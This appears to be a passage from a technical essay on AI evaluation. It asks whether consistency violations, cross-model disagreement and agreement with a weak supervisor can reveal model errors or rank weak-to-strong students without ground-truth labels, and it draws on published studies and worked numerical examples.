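Paleka and colleagues hope that their result will extend to smarter forecasters and longer time horizons. They wrote 3,000 checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028, so that people can compare forecasters before the outcomes are known. Their evidence comes from questions that resolved in the spring and summer of 2024, and from forecasters ranging from a small Llama model to the best systems of that year. Using the benchmark to compare two leading models of similar ability would require the correlation to hold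 in a much narrower group than the one they studied.

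## How many wrong answers pass the checks

To measure how many of a model's errors the checks catch, which a correlation between violations and accuracy doesn't show, researchers take questions with known answers and vary the ones the model gets wrong to see whether its answers change. The wrong answers that don't change are the consistent errors, the term c in the error rate v/2 + c.

### Errors on financial exams

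Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, did this for OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three sets contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams for financial analysts and market technicians. The fourth, FinQA, requires calculating numbers from financial tables. The researchers varied the questions in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, rewording or translating the question, or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each way.

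Each observation covers one question and one kind of variation. It records whether the model's answer is right and how consistent its answers are across the original question and three variants. The consistency score is 1 − H/ln 4, where H is the entropy of the four answers. The score is 1 when all four agree, 0.59 when three agree, 0.5 when they split evenly between two answers, and 0 when all four differ. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent, so all four answers had to agree.

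| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All answers | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. Discarding the inconsistent answers would remove 10% of all answers and 40% of the errors, lowering the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The checks therefore help identify wrong answers, but 60% of the errors pass them.

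Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 only reduced consistent errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, but their formula partly explains why. On a multiple-choice question, no set of four answers can score between 0.59 and 1, so every threshold in that range selects the same answers.

They also report that in 942 of the consistent errors (77.7%), the model gave the identical wrong answer on every variant. The formula again seems to explain the figure. A multiple-choice error can score 0.8 only if all four answers match, and the three multiple-choice sets contain exactly 942 consistent errors. The other 271 come from FinQA, where two answers can perhaps mean the same number without being written identically. The 77.7% is then the multiple-choice share of the consistent errors and adds little to the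 finding that 60% of errors pass the checks.

The share of wrong answers that passed the checks was 48% on the first level of the analyst exam, 58% on the harder second level, 60% on the market technician exam and 83% on FinQA.

These shares are less precise than 23,170 observations would suggest, because the observations come from only 800 questions and a mistake the model repeats can count many times. The audit also tests each kind of variation separately. A model that repeats an error when the options are shuffled may not repeat it when the question is translated, so an evaluator who ran all ten kinds on every question could catch more than 40% of the errors.

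Nine of the ten kinds of variation leave the correct answer unchanged, but after a negation, matching answers contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues warn that these cases may come from a failure to notice the negation. Only 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors are negation cases, and counting all of them as inconsistent would reduce the share that passes from 60% to 58%.

### Errors that depend on the wording

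For paraphrases, we can ask how likely a model is to answer a second wording correctly after getting the first one wrong. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) provides the data needed for this. People wrote 7,782 paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense problems, and one of the researchers checked them. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the proposed conclusion is that she is getting a strike. The model must decide whether this conclusion becomes more or less likely given that the ball falls in the gutter first.

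Their measure splits the variance in correctness, which is e(1 − e) for an error rate e, into a part due to wording and a part due to differences between problems. The second part is the Var in the formula for paraphrase disagreement given earlier. If d is the rate at which the model gets one of two wordings right and the other wrong, then

share of variance due to wording = (d/2) / [e(1 − e)]

RoBERTa, an older language model fine-tuned for the task, had an error rate of 15.4% and a disagreement rate of 9.9% on one of the four sets of problems. The share is 0.0495/0.130, or 38%. Across the four sets, the published figures give 37% to 45% for RoBERTa and 43% to 58% for DeBERTa, a newer model of a similar type.

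The chance that a second wording corrects an error is a share of errors, not of variance, so we divide d/2 by e alone. For RoBERTa on the same set this is 0.0495/0.154, or 32%. Across the four sets it ranges from 29% to 37% for RoBERTa and from 35% to 45% for DeBERTa, so more than half of the errors remain after one rewording. This is close to the 60% on the financial questions, but that may be a coincidence, because these models are much weaker than GPT 5.5 and the test uses one extra wording instead of three.

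On three of the four sets, RoBERTa was more consistent on paraphrases written by language models than on those written by people, which differed more from the original sentences. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write their variants, so variants written by people might have exposed more errors.

Srikanth and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on between 1% and 100% of the training examples. With 5% or less, the model gave the same prediction for every problem, so it was highly consistent but right about half the time. With more examples it became more accurate and less consistent. Anyone who chose the version with the fewest paraphrase violations would have picked one that had learned almost nothing. By contrast, models that saw more text in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text, were both more accurate and more consistent.

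### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied how the two kinds of error change with model size. Tan, Sun and colleagues asked nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, questions about science and trivia. Each model gave its most likely answer and then 15 more with some randomness. The researchers counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing.

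Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. The violation rate can therefore fall faster than the error rate. Suppose a small model makes inconsistent errors on 30% of questions and self-consistent errors on 10%, and a larger model makes them on 5% and 10%. If right answers never vary, the share of questions with a violation falls from 30% to 5%, while the error rate falls only from 40% to 15%. The violation rate still ranks these two models correctly. But a third model with 5% inconsistent and 3% self-consistent errors would have the same violation rate as the second and about half its error rate. As models improve, more of the difference between them may lie in errors that the checks can't detect.

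Tan and colleagues then scored methods for detecting errors by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

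Methods that detect errors by measuring variation across sampled answers almost inevitably fail on self-consistent errors. An error counts as self-consistent only if every sampled answer agrees, so its measured variation is nearly zero. Correct answers sometimes vary, and these methods then rate them as more likely to be wrong than the errors. Methods that don't rely on sampling also did worse on self-consistent errors. One used a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's internal activations. It scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones.

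Because the nine models differ in more than size, the comparison can't isolate a cause. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran a cleaner experiment on two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning. The weights are identical in both modes. He sampled eight answers per question and measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question coincide:

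C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that equal a particular wrong answer a. If there are six wrong answers, of which four are the same and the other two match each other, C is (12 + 2)/30 = 0.47.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons (both models on five benchmarks). For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%. The remaining problems are presumably harder, which could by itself change how errors cluster. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning, and C rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. Reasoning thus improved accuracy, but a wrong answer that remained was more likely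 to recur when the model answered again.

In some cases the more consistent model is no more accurate. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 82%. That answer was right on 48% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 52% for mini. On questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions of both models. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, but the two models were equally accurate.

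Ding also shuffled the answer options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across the different orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Some answers that look stable when a model sees the same question 50 times therefore depend on the position of the options. Tan and colleagues only repeated the same question, so some of the errors they counted as self-consistent might fail a check that reordered the options or reworded the question.

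*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a similar problem with a quite different check. The researchers asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, then asked each model whether its own output had that property. Models that were more self-consistent were also more likely to repeat physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark scores. The mistakes came from a collection of known failures, so the result covers particular errors rather than overall accuracy.

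### Asking a second model

If a model makes the same mistake every time, another model might still disagree with it. This requires that the two models make different mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore trained a second probe on the activations of another model as it read the first model's answer. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Training the probes requires labelled questions, but they also helped on a different set of questions.

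Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that comparing models does not detect consistent errors. On 4,264 items that both GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered, they expected about 45 shared errors of any kind if the two models failed independently. They found 282, or 6.3 times the expected number. On 159 of those items, both models made consistent errors. That is 3.5 times the expected number, but the comparison is uneven because the 45 covers shared errors of every kind.

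These results conflict less than they seem to, because 9.6% is a share of one model's errors and 3.5 is a ratio to chance. If Llama3.1-70B made self-consistent errors on 3% of all questions, the overlap expected by chance would be 3% or less, and 9.6% would be at least three times that. Overlap above chance is also unsurprising, since some questions are hard for every model.

The overlap on the financial questions still appears much larger. An expected 45 shared errors implies that each model got roughly 10% of the items wrong, or about 440 items. The 282 shared errors would then be about 64% of each model's errors. The other model would have been right on at least a third of the items each model got wrong, so comparing their answers would still expose many errors. It would also expose shared errors where the two models chose different wrong answers.

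Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions, where two models can be wrong in many ways, while most of the financial questions offered only a few options. Tan's models were also older and differed greatly in size, and a larger model may know what the smaller one doesn't. Mistakes in the answer key can also add to the overlap, because every model that answers a mislabelled question correctly will appear to share an error. Ding found a few GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.

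*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured overlap in wrong answers on a much larger scale, across 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. According to the paper's regression, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time when both are wrong.

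Agreement among many models is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models also share errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because an unexpected outcome pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction.

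Disagreement between models can still be a better signal than a model's doubts about its own answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how unexpected it found each token, or piece of text. If the second model gives token t a probability pₜ, the score for an answer of T tokens is

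exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

In their example, the first model generates the claim that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, so the score is high, which indicates a likely error. The method needs no labels or training.

On MMLU, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana also compared two slower methods on pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 points. One checks whether the second model's own answer matches the first model's. The other is semantic entropy, computed from ten answers by the first model.

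| Benchmark | Second model gives the same answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA without reference text | 0.79 | 0.80 |

So one answer from a second model was much more informative than ten answers from the first on two of these benchmarks, and about as informative on the third.

The cross-model score loses its advantage when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge. When Qwen2.5-7B checked trivia answers by Mistral-7B, a model of almost equal accuracy, the cross-model score had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85. Across the model pairs tested on trivia, the cross-model score worked better when the second model was more accurate than the first. On MMLU the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and pairs of similar-sized models from different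 families worked well.

Gorbett and Jana tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. Someone evaluating the strongest available model has no stronger model to check it against, and the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the next-strongest models will share more of its mistakes than small models share with each other. Two student models trained on the same weak labels could share even more.

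## Students fine-tuned on one supervisor's labels

An engineer choosing between students compares models that are much more alike than GPT-4o and a small Llama. The students all learned the same task from the same weak labels and started from the same base model, or at least the same family. They differ in training method, length of training or size. Differences in general ability probably explain part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy among unrelated models, but they can contribute much less among students of one base model, which start with the same knowledge. These students still differ in how well training has drawn out that knowledge and in how many of the supervisor's mistakes they have learned.

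A student that has barely begun to train may answer erratically. More training then makes it both more consistent and more accurate, so its violation rate would fall as its accuracy rises. But a student that is learning its supervisor's mistakes can also become more consistent while its accuracy falls. Finding out which effect is larger requires measurement.

No published study appears to have fine-tuned several students on one supervisor's weak labels, counted their violations on negated or paraphrased questions, and plotted the counts against accuracy on the ground truth. The closest studies either fine-tune without a weak supervisor or use a label-free signal other than logical contradiction.

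### The closest measurements

*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) compares three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one with standard fine-tuning, and one fine-tuned with the paper's method for making answers consistent. People judged whether the answers to paraphrased questions were right. The two fine-tuned versions were about equally accurate, but the one trained for consistency more often answered both paraphrases in a pair correctly.

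If two versions of a model are equally accurate, the one with fewer consistency violations must also get both paraphrases wrong more often. Suppose two versions each answer 60% of questions correctly. The first gets both paraphrases right on 45% of pairs, exactly one right on 30% and neither on 25%. The second gets both right on 52%, exactly one on 16% and neither on 32%. The violation rate falls from 30% to 16%, but the error rate is the same.

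*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) supports the same conclusion with a comparison of reading-comprehension models trained on different weightings of two objectives. The test paired each passage with a version in which the negation applied to something else. In one comparison, one model was slightly less accurate than the other but got both answers right in the same share of pairs. If accuracy counts both members of a pair, the less accurate model must have got exactly one answer right in fewer pairs, so it would have ranked higher on violation rate.

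Chang and colleagues choose a checkpoint without using labels. Their rule finds the most common answer to each question across a run's checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. It tests consistency between versions of a model instead of versions of a question. On mathematics, it chose checkpoints that were 0.85 percentage points more accurate than those with the lowest loss on held-out answers (95% interval 0.36 to 1.40). On 12 new runs with commonsense questions, this advantage was 1.08 points, but the rule beat the last checkpoint by only 0.12 points (−0.03 to 0.28), which could be chance.

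Chang and colleagues also showed how easily chance can make one checkpoint look better than another. They chose the checkpoint with the highest true accuracy on half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half. Any study of violation rates would have to guard against such chance differences.

Their models learned from reference answers, which may be why the last checkpoint was hard to beat. With weak labels, later checkpoints can be worse, so a good selection rule can help more. The rule of Chang and colleagues could also fail more badly with weak labels, because if most checkpoints in a run have learned the same supervisor mistake, the most common answer is that mistake.

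Unsupervised validation means choosing between versions of a model by a score computed from their predictions alone. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) notes that these methods assume the score, such as the model's uncertainty, correlates with accuracy. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) tested several such scores on image classifiers that differed in one setting of the method used to adapt them to new images. Two leading scores worked well on three sets of corrupted or unusual images. On a set of medical tissue images, the models selected with them were 8.0 and 23.5 points less accurate than the best one available, and an engineer without labels would have had no warning of this.

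*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) describes a method for choosing when to stop training if some of the labels are wrong. It tracks how the model's predictions on its own training examples change, and stops when the model moves from learning the correct labels to learning the wrong ones. This is close to what the engineer needs, but Burns and colleagues point out that a weak supervisor's errors depend on the question, which makes them much harder to deal with than errors spread evenly at random. Accuracy also doesn't always fall late in training. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that in the larger networks it studied, fitting the noisy labels did no visible harm and stopping early didn't help.

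For models trained by reinforcement learning, *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) selects checkpoints by their rewards on the examples where the model is most uncertain. The method needs no validation data, but if the weak supervisor provides the reward, it inherits the supervisor's mistakes.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy can even change sign depending on which models are compared. Lunardi and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of questions that a model answered consistently across paraphrases. The correlation was 0.79 among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, but −0.51 among smaller ones. Many students in openly published weak-to-strong experiments have 7 to 14 billion parameters, so they fall in the smaller group. Part of the negative correlation may come from poor models that choose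 the same option every time, which a properly trained student wouldn't do.

### How far students of one supervisor differ

A violation rate is useful only if the candidates differ enough in accuracy for the choice to matter. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) provide a good test of this in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in seven ways on the same weak labels. One way was plain fine-tuning, five changed the training objective, and the seventh was their own method. They did this for two supervisors (GPT-2 and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model) and three sets of yes-or-no questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

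| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | Worst of seven | Best of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ (science) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ (reading) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA (commonsense) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 83.9 |

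The best and worst students differ by 7 to 9 points under GPT-2 and by 2.5 to 4 points under the better supervisor. On BoolQ, three of the seven students trained on GPT-2's labels were less accurate than GPT-2. A selection rule that reliably avoided those three would be useful even if it couldn't rank the other four.

The engineer can't just copy the method that did best elsewhere, because a method's ranking can change with the supervisor. On SciQ, one of the modified objectives gave the worst student under GPT-2 but the second-best under the larger supervisor, behind only Lang, Huang and Li's own method. Their method came first in all six rows, though it also learns from correctly labelled questions in other datasets. They did not measure consistency violations, so the measure remains untested on their students.

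### Copying the supervisor

Burns and colleagues directly studied how much students copy their supervisors. Both came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap on language tasks, but only about 10% on reward modelling.

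They measured copying by how often the student and the supervisor agreed on test questions. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is evidence of copied mistakes. A student that answered everything correctly would agree with a 70%-accurate supervisor on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If it agrees on 80%, it must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions.

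Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on questions that the supervisor had got wrong. This surprised the researchers, because larger students were better able to imitate their supervisors and were trained to do so. So when students differ in size, less agreement tends to go with higher accuracy. If larger students also contradict themselves less, size alone would make violations correlate with errors across students of different sizes. The correlation would then be little help in judging which of two students of equal size is better.

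Students can also differ in training objective. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student's answer towards the weak label. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which pulls the answer towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's verdict

The weak label is the supervisor's probability of yes, and the student's verdict is 1 if its own probability of yes exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold and α are both 0.5. Under plain fine-tuning, the target is 0.3, and the student learns to answer no. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep answering yes.

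For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced students' agreement with their supervisors, mainly because the students copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched its supervisor's labels less often than the correct ones. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

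The confidence loss would probably affect the violation rate too, but nobody has reported by how much. The loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it should remove contradictions whether the student's more common answer is right or wrong.

Training length matters most when the student is much larger than its supervisor, because accuracy in those cases tended to peak early and then fall. When the two models were similar in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training. On language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and on reward modelling it recovered about 5 points more.

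These figures are an upper limit on what any label-free stopping rule could achieve in the same experiments. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and a student trained on the ground truth reaches 90%, recovering another 15% of the gap adds 3 percentage points of accuracy. The confidence loss lowered this limit. For the largest differences in size between supervisor and student, the advantage of stopping at the best moment over stopping by the weak labels fell from about 15% of the gap to about 5%.

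### Three checkpoints from one run

A made-up run shows how a violation rate could mislead an engineer when accuracy peaks and then falls. On negation pairs the error rate is again v/2 + c, half the violation rate plus the share of pairs with both answers wrong. Suppose the engineer saves three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Violation rate v | Both wrong c | Error rate e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 8% | 18% |
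| Middle | 10% | 9% | 14% |
| Late | 4% | 16% | 18% |

The engineer sees only the column for v and would keep the late checkpoint, which is no better than the early one and 4 points worse than the middle one. The violation rate ranks the early and middle checkpoints correctly. After the middle checkpoint, the student contradicts itself less but makes more coherent mistakes. The drop in violations removes 3 points of error, but the increase in c adds 7.

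High agreement with the supervisor could warn that a student is not much more accurate than its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, their error rates can't differ by more than the share of answers on which they disagree. Suppose the supervisor's error rate is 20% and the early, middle and late checkpoints disagree with it on 22%, 14% and 4% of answers. The late checkpoint's error rate must then be between 16% and 24%, so it is at best slightly more accurate than its supervisor. The middle checkpoint's error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

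The engineer now knows that the late checkpoint almost copies the supervisor, so its low violation rate may reflect the supervisor's habits. This doesn't prove that the middle checkpoint is better, since 34% would be much worse than 24%. The calculation also needs an estimate of the supervisor's error rate, which the engineer may have from easier questions that people can check.

### Similarity before training

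Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether one can predict a student's gain before training it. They reasoned that a supervisor has more to teach a student that knows different things. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks with the confidence loss.

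Two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing else in common, so Goel and colleagues corrected for this. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies as the supervisor and student would agree if their errors were independent. On yes-or-no questions, a supervisor that is right 79% of the time and a student that is right 75% of the time would agree by chance on 0.79 × 0.75 + 0.21 × 0.25 = 64.5%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.645)/(1 − 0.645) = 0.44. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.15. The full version of κ uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

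The correlation between this similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, so students gained more on tasks where they were less like their supervisors. Much of this came from the accuracy gap between the two models. Controlling for that gap left a much weaker correlation of −0.35, with a 95% interval of about −0.47 to −0.21 if the 180 training runs are treated as independent.

This predictor can help an engineer choose a supervisor, but it can't rank several versions of one student. Goel and colleagues measured similarity between the supervisor and the untrained student, and that similarity is the same for every student that shares a base model, a supervisor and a task. The predictor also needs some ground truth, because its chance correction uses both models' accuracy.

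Their breakdown of the trained students' answers is more useful here because it separates copying from learning. When the supervisor was wrong and a student trained on the ground truth was right, the weakly trained students were right 71.9% of the time. The tasks have two options, so the other 28.1% of the time they gave the supervisor's wrong answer. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on the ground truth was wrong, the weakly trained students were right 42.2% of the time. A student therefore picks up both correct answers and mistakes from its supervisor, and the rate at which they agree doesn't distinguish the two.

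### What a student inherits

Mathematical work on simpler models explains when a student's disagreement with its supervisor is a good sign. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain to its misfit, the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's. In the simplest case, the student can represent the true function and learns whichever function it can represent that best matches the weak labels. Its gain then equals its misfit, so if the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is 0.15. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends this relation to the losses used in classification, under conditions on the set of functions the student can learn.

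If the assumption held, misfit would be an excellent score, because it needs no ground truth. Li and Cai use the example with u, z and v from the opening section to show what happens when it fails. The supervisor answers 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z, and its misfit is 1 whatever the truth is. If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor was right about v, and dropping v makes the student's squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's. If the truth is −½u − v, the supervisor was wrong about v, and dropping it makes the student's squared error 3 lower.

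Their general result is that a student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest. In another of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. In a simulated set of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave like this. Their theory also covers only linear learners, so it doesn't directly describe a language model fine-tuned in seven different ways.

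One of their formulas applies to any two fixed students a and b under squared error:

error(a) − error(b) = mean of a² − mean of b² − 2 × mean of [truth × (a − b)]

The engineer can calculate everything except the last term, which depends on the truth only where the two students differ. When two students give the same yes-or-no answer, both are right or both are wrong, so only the questions on which they differ can make one more accurate than the other.

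If experts can label a few questions, choosing only from those on which two checkpoints differ greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose the checkpoints differ on 8% of held-out questions. An expert answers 100 of those, chosen at random, and the later checkpoint is right on 60 and the earlier one on the other 40. The later checkpoint's estimated advantage over all questions is then 8% × (0.60 − 0.40) = 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.8. A random sample of 100 questions from the whole set would include only about eight on which the checkpoints differ. Where experts can answer a hundred questions, a violation rate should be compared with this method.

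### A direct test

To test whether violations rank students by accuracy, researchers would need the true answers and many students fine-tuned from one base model, on one task, with one supervisor's labels. The students should differ in what engineers actually vary: the training objective, learning rate, length of training, sample of weak labels and random seed. The seven methods compared by Lang, Huang and Li are a convenient start. Researchers should compare students of different sizes separately, since size alone could produce a correlation.

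The number of students needed depends on the weakest correlation the study should detect. If the true correlation is 0.5, about 29 students give an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 students, and 0.2 requires about 194. A correlation of 0.3 would let an engineer pick the better of two students only about 60% of the time, so a weaker correlation would have little practical value. Around 90 students per group is therefore a reasonable target. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the study should count runs when it calculates uncertainty.

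It also needs enough test questions. If two students differ on 10% of answers, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1 point with 1,000 questions and 0.45 with 5,000. Under the better supervisor in the table above, the gap between worst and best was 2.5 to 4 points, so 1,000 questions would leave much of the ranking uncertain.

The researchers need correct labels for every version of a question to measure c as well as v. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) tests fine-tuned models on the BECEL test sets, which already include labeled negated, paraphrased and reordered versions of standard language tasks. The researchers should compute the violation rate and the accuracy on different sets of questions, so that a lucky sample can't improve both numbers.

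The supervisor's own violation rate is an essential baseline. In the made-up run, the student's rate falls from 10% to 4% between the middle and late checkpoints. If the supervisor's rate is 3%, the drop may only mean that the student is becoming more like its supervisor. If the supervisor's rate is 25%, the student has not copied most of the supervisor's contradictions, although it may still have copied mistakes that are consistent with each other. The base model before fine-tuning and a student trained on the ground truth would provide two more baselines.

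The main result should be the correlation between violations and errors after controlling for agreement with the supervisor. Controlling for agreement could change the answer in either direction. Take two possible sets of correlations:

| | Violations and errors | Agreement and errors | Violations and agreement | Violations and errors, controlling for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying adds contradictions | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
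| Copying removes contradictions | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.58 |

In the top row, the violation rate mostly repeats information from the agreement rate, though it looks useful. In the bottom row it looks useless, because students that copy more make more errors but contradict themselves less. Among students that copy equally, it would be a fairly good guide to accuracy.

The study should repeat this for several supervisors and tasks and calculate the correlation within each group, since pooling would mix in differences between groups. It should also report the chosen student's accuracy, because the student with the fewest violations can be a poor choice even when the correlation is fairly high. The fair baselines are the last checkpoint, the student that agrees best with held-out weak labels, and the checkpoint chosen by Chang and colleagues' rule. Two groups of 90 students would take 180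 training runs, as many as Goel and colleagues have already done.

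## Cases in which a consistent model repeats its supervisor's errors

The late checkpoint in the made-up run contradicted itself on few pairs because it had learned mistakes and repeated them in both versions of a question. A student can learn such mistakes whenever its supervisor's errors follow a rule.

### How a shared myth becomes a consistent error

Suppose a supervisor believes every popular myth, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Its weak labels are right on most questions and wrong on myths. Fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the labels, even the wrong ones. The student can match all of them by answering with what most people believe, but it would miss the labels on myths if it always answered truthfully. Giving the popular answer is easy to learn if the student already learned during pretraining what most people believe.

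The student then applies this rule to questions it has not seen. It answers yes when asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains, and no when asked whether they use more than a tenth. It also answers yes to "Does nine-tenths of the brain go unused?" and to "Do people use less than a fifth of their brains?", a yes that follows from its first answer. All four answers are wrong, but they pass the negation, paraphrase and consequence checks because they would all be correct if the myth were true.

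Suppose a supervisor answers 85 of 100 test questions correctly and gets the other 15 wrong because they are about myths it believes. A student that has learned the supervisor's rule gets the same score. The evaluator asks the student each question in four versions: the original, its negation and two paraphrases. The student gives 340 right answers and 60 wrong ones, and it never contradicts itself. On the negation pairs, v is zero and c is 15%.

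The supervisor's rule can also depend on a surface feature of what it judges. A small model that grades programs might approve any program with many explanatory comments. A student that learns this rule will answer yes when asked whether a well-commented program does what the customer asked, and no when asked whether it fails to. Both questions are about the same program, with the same comments, so the answers are consistent whether or not the program works.

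Paraphrases catch a rule more easily if it depends on the wording itself, as the film-review rule studied by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan did.

### Errors with no rule to learn

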